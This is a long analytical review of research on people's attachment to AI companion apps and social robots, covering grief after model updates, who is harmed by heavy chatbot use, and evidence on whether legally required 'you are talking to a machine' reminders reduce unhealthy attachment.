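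An update to a language agent affects every user at once and the company can reverse it, whereas AIBO robots break down one at a time. Users of the agent therefore have a reason to protest together and to describe their grief as vividly as they can. Their grief may be sincere, but they have more to gain from describing it than the grieving owner of an AIBO that nobody could repair.

An altered companion also keeps talking, which makes it harder to say what the user has lost. De Freitas and colleagues cite research showing that when people judge whether someone with a neurodegenerative disease is still the same person, changes in moral character or personality matter more than memory loss. If people judge companions in the same way, an update that keeps a companion's name and memories but makes it colder could make it seem like a stranger, whereas a worn-out AIBO may stop walking without becoming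 colder toward its owner.

### What users wrote after two updates

In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), De Freitas, Castelo and two colleagues studied both updates as natural experiments, comparing people before and after a change that the researchers had not arranged. Boles reports that they classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each update.

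The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas adds that users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health and about wanting the old version back.

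The stronger reaction to Replika's update is consistent with its users having closer relationships with their chatbots. But Luka also removed a sexual feature that people had paid for, and did so without warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. Any of these differences might explain why Replika's users were more upset.

The 2024 version of the research, which has different figures, rules out the time of year and a general dislike of updates as explanations for the reaction to Replika. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the update, but fell by one point over the same weeks of the previous year and by four points around another Replika update.

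The number of users who were upset is harder to estimate. Posts on the Replika forums rose from 93 to 374 a day, but contented users had no new reason to write. The software used to identify sadness was also imperfect. The researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad and found that 60 linked sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing it completely.

Users also complained as customers. After the update, 321 posts mentioned a refund, while 63 contained terms from a list of mental-health concerns. Some users may have wanted a refund and also wanted their companion restored.

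### Mourning or disappointment?

To separate grief from disappointment, the 2026 study had Replika users imagine losing their companion, a pet and several favourite things, such as an app or a car. They expected to mourn the pet most and the companion second. But they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion than about losing the other technologies.

The 2024 version gives figures for a survey of this kind with 120 users. They first rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, so that these feelings would be less likely to affect their answers about mourning. They then rated, on a 100-point scale, whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. Mourning ratings averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

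Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app (75.4) as by losing Replika (74.9), but they expected to mourn the app significantly less. Annoyance at losing a useful product would not explain this difference.

However, these were predictions, and people may be wrong about how they would feel. The researchers also recruited participants through Replika's official forums, with help from the company's chief executive, so they probably reached some of its most devoted users. Even if participants predicted correctly that they would mourn, this would not establish attachment in the strict sense, since people also mourn those they look after.

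Two experiments in the 2024 version tested which aspects of an update upset people. In the first, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined their companion becoming cold and rejecting their attempts to spend time together rated their expected mourning at an average of 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. When the company let users go back to the original, the average fell to 39 for the cold companion but rose to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference.

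In the second experiment, 302 users imagined either no change to their companion or one of two improvements. Mourning averaged 14 with no change and 21 if the companion became better at understanding language. It averaged 40 if the companion could now talk to thousands more people and be in love with hundreds of them at once. Users agreed that both changes made the app more capable, so the third group was not simply upset about a worse service. But they may have been jealous rather than grieving the loss of their companion.

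### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written on X by only 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional relationship with the model and 13% expressed practical reliance on it. Both figures include the 6% that expressed both. More than half of all the posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories.

Some posts were about one particular companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote. Another wrote that the chatbot "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed", which describes a safe haven. But people were posting publicly to change a company's mind, and Lai warns that they may have exaggerated their grief or outrage.

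Other users objected mainly to losing a choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. To find out whether this complaint appeared alongside grief, Lai used software to search the posts for words about lost choice, users' rights, and grief or betrayal.

| Language in the post | Posts that mentioned lost choice | Other posts | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
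| Users' rights | 27.7% | 14.9% | 1.85 (1.28 to 2.68) |
| Grief, attachment or betrayal | 19.3% | 13.4% | 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) |

Lai concludes that losing a choice was associated with protests about rights but not with grief. The figures support this only weakly, because the two intervals overlap heavily. The contrast is sharper for posts that explicitly described the loss of choice, with ratios of 2.05 for rights and 1.12 for grief, but there were only 72 such posts.

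A larger analysis also suggests that the campaign was about more than lost companions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and a similar share concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o. Another 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

Users also complained that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether they were less empathetic and, judging by its title, found that they were not. Users might still have missed GPT-4o's style.

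Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes, however, that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. Posts with a protest hashtag can't show how common grief was among ChatGPT users overall.

### Grief that others do not recognise

The AIBO owners could take their robots to a temple, where a priest treated the loss as real, but people who lose a chatbot may be mocked. Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* describes the response on X to a woman's letter about losing her AI boyfriend after the GPT-5 update, including one person who told her to make up an imaginary friend because "it's free".

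Psychologists call grief disenfranchised when other people do not accept the mourner's right to it. A writer named Hollis, as summarised by A11y Paradise, describes "digitally disenfranchised grief" in a woman called Andrea. A Replika update had changed the speech, gender and memory of her companion, Xander. "I try not to cry in front of my husband," she said. She refused to delete Xander and kept paying for her subscriptions, but she also tried to get the money back.

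This is a second-hand account of one person, but Andrea seems to have had both grief and a complaint about a product, which shows how hard it is to separate the two.

Users also have no obvious point at which to start mourning. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that companions end without closure for users, and that no platform has yet deliberately designed an ending. The next update might also restore a companion that still answers to its old name. Secrecy and uncertainty plausibly prolong grief, but none of these studies compared users whose friends took the loss seriously with users who had to hide it.

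### A lost companion or a lost service?

A refund or an equally good replacement should satisfy someone who is angry about losing a service, but someone attached to a particular companion should still want the original back. The protests over real updates don't show which reaction people were having, because many protesters thought the replacement was worse.

A better test would change the companion and the quality of the service separately. Researchers could recruit people who had used the same companion for many months and, with their consent, randomly assign them to one of four versions for a week:

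| | Service as good as before | Slower replies and more errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Same character** | Nothing lost | Only quality lost |
| **New character with the same stored memories** | Only the companion lost | Both lost |

Slow replies and errors should upset people most if they mainly mind losing a service. If they have a bond with the companion, the new character should upset them more, even when it works perfectly. The researchers should also record whether people ask for the old character back and whom they turn to after a bad day.

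Deliberately taking away someone's companion, even for a week, could harm them. A company that already planned to change its companions could instead release the update to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves. This would avoid causing a loss purely for research, but it could separate the effects of changing the companion from those of changing the service only if the update changed just one of them.

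With a robot, a repairer could make the comparison during an ordinary repair. The owner of a broken AIBO could either wait two months for it or take home an identical one, with the same memory, that day. An owner who chose to wait would have little practical reason to do so, unlike the bomb-disposal operators who reportedly wanted their own robots back.

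## Who forms a bond that does harm?

Someone who grieves when a companion app changes may still have benefited from it before the change. Predicting who will be harmed therefore takes different evidence from predicting who will form a bond. Loneliness, for example, might make people more likely to grow fond of a machine but no more likely to lose control over how much they use it. Researchers have mostly studied who bonds with robots and who is harmed by using chatbots.

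### Loneliness and seeing gadgets as human

The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphise more when they lack a sense of connection to others. This is the best-known reason to expect lonely people to bond with machines. *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reported three studies supporting the proposal. The first found that people who were already lonely anthropomorphised more. In the other two, the researchers made people feel lonely, which is better evidence that loneliness was the cause.

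Attempts to repeat the first study have had mixed results. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports the same link between loneliness and anthropomorphism in 178 people, and that people anthropomorphised less after a reminder of a close, supportive relationship. But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) did not find enough evidence for the link in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*. Theirs was a Registered Report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results, so publication did not depend on finding a link. The link with long-term loneliness is therefore doubtful, although their replication did not test the effect of making people feel lonely.

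The theory is also about anthropomorphism, which need not lead to a bond. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people who wanted company saw Replika as more humanlike, yet most users stopped using it after the trial ended.

### Attachment style and a robot

Attachment style is a person's usual way of relating to people they are close to. Psychologists often describe four styles by how anxious a person is about rejection and how much they avoid intimacy. Secure people are low on both and fearful people are high on both. Preoccupied people are anxious but seek closeness, while dismissive people avoid closeness without much anxiety.

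*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) followed residents of two retirement villages to see whether a robot's style affects the bonds people form with it. Seventeen people took part, but the analysis covers only 14, aged 61 to 90. Each had eight sessions over four weeks in which the robot Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. If someone described a happy trip to Greece, Pepper replied "That sounds nice" and went on with the lesson.

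Attachment style had no significant effect on attachment to Pepper. The individual results show how little this can establish:

| Attachment style | Low attachment to Pepper | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fearful | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dismissive | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Preoccupied | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With groups of six, four and four, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Nobody had the preoccupied style, which is perhaps the most likely to lead someone to seek reassurance from a machine. The sessions lasted five to eight minutes, so each person spent at most about an hour with Pepper.

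The measure of attachment is questionable too. It was a questionnaire about attachment to objects, and two of the four people who said they would miss Pepper had scored low on it. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that older adults may not be distressed if such a robot breaks or goes away, but four out of 14 people said they would miss Pepper after an hour of lessons, which is a substantial share.

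People who saw Pepper as more humanlike reported more attachment to it (a correlation of 0.66). The published p-values fit 24 measurements better than 14 people, so the researchers probably counted some people twice. A correlation this strong would still be significant with 14 people, but several weaker correlations would not.

### Anxious attachment and chatbots

Evidence that attachment style matters is stronger for language agents. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang (2025) surveyed 504 Chinese adults who had used conversational AI. People who were more anxious about rejection reported stronger emotional attachment to the AI and more problematic use, meaning use that resembles addiction. The link was stronger among people who tended to see AI as human.

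Heng and Zhang interpret this as anxiety leading to emotional attachment, which then leads to problematic use. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) objects that the survey shows that these variables are related, but not the order in which they develop. For example, a man might become more anxious about rejection because his girlfriend is losing patience with his chatbot habit.

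The survey and the study of Pepper measured different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other. An anxious person might be no fonder of a machine than anyone else but find it harder to stop asking it for reassurance. How someone attaches to people may also be a poor predictor of how they attach to machines. Researchers at Waseda University have developed a questionnaire that measures anxiety and avoidance towards AI. Others could use it to check whether someone who fears rejection by a partner also fears it from a chatbot.

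### What measures of AI dependence capture

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use that they found in a July 2025 search. Almost all were surveys, and most questioned people only once. Seventeen came from China, and 20 studied college or university students.

The review sorts the studies by what their questionnaires measured, whatever the researchers called it:

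| What the questionnaire measured | What tended to go with a high score |
|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem |
| Over-reliance on AI for thinking | Academic stress, trust in AI, high expectations of it |
| Emotional dependence | Loneliness, anxious attachment, seeing the AI as human or warm |

Emotional dependence is the closest to a bond, but only three studies measured it directly. Other studies that set out to examine emotional ties used addiction questionnaires instead. Researchers had adapted many of these from scales for social media, smartphones or computers, and one study borrowed items from a fast-food addiction scale.

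Some questionnaires also combine a bond and the harm it is supposed to cause in one score. One included an item on whether students found it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, which indicates loss of control. Other items covered whether ChatGPT was like an intimate friend, which indicates a bond, and whether students always preferred it for finding information, which may only mean they find it useful. On such a scale, a student who is fond of ChatGPT will score as more dependent even if she can stop whenever she likes. If a study then reports a link between bonds and dependence, part of that link comes from measuring the bond twice.

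Dagnino and colleagues argue that use is problematic only if it brings real impairment, loss of control or distress, which is close to the definition of unhealthy attachment. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) use the word "addiction" more loosely, for a tendency towards dependent behaviour, without formal diagnostic criteria. But they stress that relying on ChatGPT for companionship does not inherently lead to addiction.

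### Are younger people at greater risk?

In the few studies in the review that examined age, younger people and men reported more compulsive use. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, another 2026 review, also describes younger adults as more vulnerable to emotional dependence. But a sample of students provides little evidence about age differences when nearly everyone in it is about 20.

A year-long study of users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional and user-created characters, points slightly the other way (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Its participants were 18 to 66, and at the end of the year the older ones used chatbots slightly more intensively and slightly more for companionship, with standardised associations of 0.11 and 0.12. Young people may be more likely to try these apps, while the older people who try them may have a more specific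 need for company.

For robots, the effect of age is mostly unknown because a study usually recruits one age group. The families with a Luka had young children, and the people who met Pepper were retired, so any difference between the two groups could come from the robots rather than their ages.

### Three patterns of chatbot addiction

Surveys of students are likely to miss the worst cases. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 14 Reddit forums. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, they analysed 334 posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive, and identified three patterns.

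| Pattern | Entries | What holds the user | Common background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Fictional worlds, sometimes with many characters | Excessive daydreaming |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | A chatbot treated as a friend, partner or therapist | Loneliness |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Endless questions with instant answers | None identified |

The other 110 entries had no clear type. According to Shen and colleagues, all three patterns share the appeal of a genie that grants any wish with almost no effort.

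The most common pattern is not mainly a bond with one partner. Some roleplayers were devoted to a particular character, but others kept many stories going at once and might have been just as happy with a new character. A person can therefore lose control of their chatbot use without being attached to the chatbot in the strict sense.

Among the 83 roleplayers and 58 companion users who reported symptoms, about a third of each group wrote that chatbots interfered with other parts of their lives. Companion users more often described trouble managing their emotions (36%, compared with 17% of roleplayers). A bond may therefore affect the kind of harm more than whether harm occurs, though both groups are small.

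A few companion users valued the chatbot because they could not hurt it. One relied on it partly because, unlike a friend, it could not be disappointed. Other users, by contrast, feel obliged to look after a companion. An app that pleaded for comfort might put off someone who valued being unable to hurt it.

These entries can't show how common addiction is, because the researchers searched for people who said they had it, and one person may have written several entries. Shen and colleagues offer the entries as evidence that chatbot use can cause real harm. The entries are at least evidence that some people believe it has harmed them, which is more than most surveys of student dependence provide.

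### Which comes first, loneliness or heavy use?

Many surveys find that heavy users of chatbots are lonelier, but this can't show that chatbots cause loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to become heavy users. For example, consider an app that has no effect on loneliness and a group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom are lonely. If 30% of the lonely people become heavy users because they want company, compared with 10% of everyone else, then 43% of the heavy users will be lonely, compared with 16% of the other people.

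There would then be 140 heavy users, of whom 60 (43%) would be lonely. Among the other 860 people, 140 (16%) would be lonely. In a survey, heavy users would be more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the app had no effect on loneliness.

The app could even be helping. If it relieved the loneliness of 15 of the 60 lonely heavy users, 32% of heavy users would still be lonely, twice the rate among everyone else, so a one-time survey would make the app look harmful.

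Asking the same people repeatedly is better, because researchers can check whether loneliness rises before or after use does. But the order of events doesn't establish the cause either. A woman's growing depression might lead her to start talking to a chatbot in March and then to stop seeing her friends in June.

### Following users for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. They surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. At any one time, 26% to 30% used chatbots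 socially, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions.

When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and when they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated four months later. But the second result depended on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

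The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They asked about events such as breakups and moving house, which makes some alternative explanations less likely, but they could have missed a gradual change such as worsening depression.

Zhang and colleagues looked more directly at whether chatbots replace human company. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

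But the researchers measured time with other people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether it fell after people began using chatbots heavily or had always been low. How intensively people used chatbots at the start also had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through how much they were still using chatbots at the follow-up, when the researchers also measured well-being.

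The effects are also small. According to the estimates, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because they spent less time with other people. Zhang and colleagues write that reduced contact mainly explains the link between use and well-being. However, the remaining direct association was larger, at −0.06, though not statistically significant, so on these figures contact would explain only about a quarter of the link.

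Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, mainly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who came back had lower well-being at the start and had used the app less intensively. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but adjustment cannot show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out.

An average can also hide a group that does worse with the app. Earlier research from the same laboratory found lower well-being among Character.AI users who had few people around them and sought emotional support from the app, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). A companion seems most useful to these people, but they would probably have had lower well-being even without one.

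### Evidence of benefit

Randomised experiments avoid self-selection among chatbot users, and those by De Freitas and his colleagues found that chatbots relieved loneliness in the short term. But in the two-week trial with first-year students, the chatbot eased loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

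These experiments involve much less use than the Reddit users describe. The students had to send one message a day and sent about eight to ten on average, as Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot* reports.

An app may also help a person in one way and harm them in another. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companions that seemed emotionally intelligent improved users' mental health but might have damaged their offline relationships. For example, a man who talks to an app each evening might report better mental health while his wife reports that their marriage has got worse.

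### Why robots are a better guide to bonds than to harm

The chatbot studies are larger than most robot studies, and the machines are available for far more of the day.

| Study | People | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper (van Maris and colleagues) | 14 | At most 64 minutes over four weeks |
| Luka (Zhao and McEwen) | 20 families | 180 days, then light use for years |
| Companion robots (Takada and colleagues) | 259 owners | Two months of activity logs |
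| ChatGPT (Fang and colleagues) | 981 | At least 140 minutes over four weeks |
| Character.AI (Zhang and colleagues) | 439 at follow-up | About a year between surveys |
| Social use of any chatbot (Folk and Dunn) | 2,149, under a third of them social users at any one time | Four surveys over a year |

Small studies can detect a common response, such as naming a robot or stroking it, but they will usually miss a rare harm. If 1% of users came to serious harm, a study of 14 people would have an 87% chance of including none of them. Even if researchers had checked all 14 and found no harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

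Rare harms matter more for language agents because so many people use them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) put the combined number of users of popular companion services in the hundreds of millions. If one user in a thousand were harmed, that would be 100,000 people in every hundred million, yet a survey of 439 users would probably include none of them.

Researchers who study robots have also rarely measured dependence. They have recorded liking, touch, hormones and what owners say about their machines, but seldom whether owners have tried and failed to use them less, or now see less of their friends. The main exception is the encouraging care-home study of robot seals, but the residents shared those seals, while a companion app is usually private.

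Most robots would also be hard to use compulsively. They repeat themselves and run out of battery, and few people take one to work. Someone who would lose control of their use of a companion app might own a LOVOT for years without trouble, so the lack of reported harm among robot owners may be due to the robots' limits rather than the owners' resilience.

Robot research offers little evidence about loss of control, but its evidence on bonds transfers better because some of the same traits appear in studies of both robots and chatbots. People who saw Pepper as more humanlike were more attached to it, and people who see an AI as human also tend to be more emotionally dependent on chatbots. Both findings are correlations from questionnaires, but they concern the same kind of response.

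Research on how harm develops is at an early stage, even for chatbots. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, because conversations with chatbots are usually private. Court cases can show how a relationship became dangerous, but like the Reddit posts, they leave out everyone whose relationship did not.

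To compare robots and apps directly, researchers could recruit people who have neither, measure their loneliness and attachment style, and randomly assign each person a LOVOT or a companion app. Every few months for a year, they would ask both groups whether they could control their use, how distressed they felt and how much time they spent with other people. If anxious people in both groups grew fond of what they were given, but only those with the app lost control of their use, then studies of robots would be a good guide to who bonds with an app but a poor guide to who is harmed by the bond.

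## Does reminding people that it is a machine reduce unhealthy attachment?

If some users can't control their use of a companion app, perhaps the easiest remedy is to remind them that they are talking to a machine. California and New York require chatbots to give regular reminders, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The idea is that people will feel less close to a chatbot, and depend on it less, if they remember that it can't feel human emotion.

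Reminding people that a robot or language agent is a machine may not reduce their attachment, because the attachment may not depend on a false belief that a reminder could correct. They may already know that it is a machine, or they may change their mind about it and stay just as fond of it.

Research on robots at work and at home gives some reason to doubt that reminding people they are using a machine reduces unhealthy attachment. Many bomb-disposal operators and Roomba owners grew fond of robots they knew were machines. Users of language agents, including some whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed, are often just as aware that they are talking to a machine. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users gave their conversations emotional significance "despite knowing they are artificial".

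So people can bond with a machine without holding a false belief about what it is. A false belief might still strengthen the bond, since people who see a machine as more humanlike tend to report more attachment to it. If seeing it that way increases attachment, a reminder that made the machine seem less human could weaken the bond even in someone who already knew it was a machine.

### What the laws require

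California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It treats adults and minors differently.

| Who sees the notice | When | What the notice must convey |
|---|---|---|
| Any user | If a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| Users the company knows are minors | No set time | The user is interacting with AI |
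| Users the company knows are minors | By default, at least every three hours in a continuing interaction | The user should take a break, and the chatbot is not human |

This law does not require Replika to remind an adult who already knows it is a machine. An earlier version of the bill would have required a notice for every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that, according to the California Assembly's *SB 243* analysis.

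In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which repeals California's three-hour reminder and the other provisions for known minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies that admit children will instead have more duties, including risk assessments and protective default settings. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of these duties start on 1 July. As of early December 2026, the three-hour reminder is still in force.

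The reminder may miss many heavy users. A teenager who opens an app ten times a day for twenty minutes each time spends more than three hours on it, but might never see the reminder if the company counts each visit as a new interaction.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

Children are especially inclined to see machines as human, so a correction has more room to change their view. For *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 children aged 8 and 9 in the Netherlands spend about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which played a guessing game with them, told them a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she used the interruptions to explain what the robot lacked, such as intelligence, emotions and a sense of self. After the story, for example, she said that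 someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand. The other children heard unrelated facts of the same length, such as that fairytales often feature dragons and wizards.

| Average rating (1–5) | Heard what the robot lacks | Heard unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| The robot has humanlike capacities | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| The robot is similar to me | 1.89 | 2.74 |
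| Being with the robot feels like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness to the robot | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The explanations greatly changed what children believed about the robot's mind and somewhat lowered their trust in it, but had no statistically significant effect on how close they felt to it. All the other differences are significant.

The explanations may have had a small effect on closeness that the study missed. The published figures are compatible with anything from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of nearly 0.4. The children's beliefs may also have changed less than the results suggest, because the questions about the robot's capacities closely matched what the experimenter had just told them, and they may have been repeating it. When the children placed the robot on a nine-point scale from human to machine, the averages were 6.0 with the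 explanations and 5.0 without.

Two other experiments, in which the robot described itself, had conflicting results. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or did not mention this. Children who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. The analysis linked both effects to seeing the robot as less humanlike, as advocates of reminders would expect.

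But when van Straten, Peter and colleagues tried a self-description with 168 children aged 7 to 10, the children only saw the robot as less similar to themselves. The researchers also let some of the children see that a person was controlling the robot, which made it seem less autonomous and less humanlike. Neither intervention affected trust or closeness. The one experiment that found an effect on closeness was the largest, so the effect may be real but small.

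The kind of information children get about a robot may also matter. Van Straten and colleagues cite earlier research in which children learned about a robot's technology and controlled it themselves, yet felt no less companionship with it. Children can apparently accept that people built a robot and still think it has a mind. If adults reason similarly, a notice that a chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" might not change a user's belief that it has feelings. The law requires a statement about what the chatbot is, whereas the more successful robot experiments told children what the robot could not think or feel.

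None of this is evidence about unhealthy attachment. The children in the 2020 experiment had known Nao for 12 minutes, and feeling close to a new robot is very different from being unable to stop using one. A reminder might also work differently on a child who has had a robot for a year.

### Labels on chatbots

Being told that a partner is an AI can make people feel less close to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students in Germany exchanged written answers to eight personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, with an unseen partner. The partner's answers were prepared in advance and came from either real students or a language model. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had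 written the answers.

Afterwards, participants chose one of nine pictures to show how close they felt. The average was 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human and 3.72 for those who thought it was an AI. The AI label reduced closeness but did not prevent it, since people with an "AI" partner still felt about one point closer at the end than near the start.

This supports the part of California's law that covers people who would otherwise be fooled. It is less relevant to reminders, because it compares believing that a companion is human with believing that it is an AI. Someone who has downloaded a companion app already believes that it is an AI.

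*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a constant reminder. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot built to take their side. Some of them saw the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the conversation throughout. The banner had no detectable effect on any outcome, including trust, whether people felt understood and cared for, and whether they wanted to use the chatbot again.

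Two other banners warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and one added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it. But people who saw them felt just as understood and cared for as those who saw no banner, were just as sure they had been in the right, and were no more willing to repair the conflict.

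The result on feeling understood and cared for is the most relevant to attachment because it measures responsiveness. A warning can evidently lower people's opinion of a chatbot without making its attention less comforting.

Another experiment makes it less likely that people simply ignored the plain banner. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a chatbot, and some saw a label identifying it as AI. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it correctly afterwards. Yet their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 for people who saw no label, and they felt about as warmly towards the chatbot. The study ruled out an effect on warmth of more than 5.2 points. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence, so a notice can work if it gives people information they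 lack.

A chatbot's conversational style may affect how close people feel to it more than a reminder that it is a machine does. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents and their parents read matched transcripts in which a chatbot helped with an everyday problem between friends, in either a "relational" or a "transparent" style. Adolescents felt closer to the relational chatbot and trusted it more, but found both about equally helpful. However, they didn't talk to the chatbot themselves, and unlike a reminder, a transparent style changes every reply.

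### Could a reminder do harm?

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, they say that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, so reminding them is unlikely to weaken the bond.

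They also suggest that a reminder could strengthen attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip about them at school or work, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. A reminder that no human is listening might therefore encourage a teenager to reveal more.

There is some evidence for the first step. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) surveyed 2,400 people. Those who saw AI as distinctly non-human and felt that its replies matched their own thinking had about 11 times the odds of having disclosed something deeply personal to an AI, compared with a baseline group. But the groups differed on both impressions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing AI as non-human, and people may have formed both impressions while confiding in the AI. By contrast, in an experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people who thought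 their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers that were no more personal.

The more serious worry is that someone whose only source of support is a chatbot may feel even lonelier when reminded that it is not a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on people who get real comfort from a chatbot and are saddened by knowing it isn't human. They warn that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message, but this doesn't show that a reminder caused the wish. No experiment has tested whether reminders cause this kind of distress.

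These arguments are slightly in tension. If users already know that the chatbot is a machine, it isn't obvious why another notice should upset them. Presumably it can upset them by bringing to mind something they know but weren't thinking about, just as a letter addressed to a dead husband can upset his widow.

Supporters of reminders can use the same distinction. A user absorbed in a late-night conversation may know that the companion is software without thinking about it, and a notice might help them stop and go to bed. California's reminder also includes advice to take a break, which could interrupt a long session whatever the user believes. The law requires the three-hour reminder only for minors, who may be more likely than adults to lose track of what a chatbot is. The experiment in which children felt less close to a robot that described its limits partly supports this reply.

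I find no stronger support for it than that.

### The missing evidence on dependence

Nobody appears to have tested whether repeated reminders make people less dependent on a companion app. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo called for this research, according to Michigan State University (2026), along with work on how to phrase the reminders. The closest evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who asked participants a single question about whether they intended to use the chatbot again. The plain banner had no detectable effect on this intention, and the stronger warnings lowered it by only 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. An intention stated after one conversation is also a poor guide to whether someone who talks to a companion every night could cut down.

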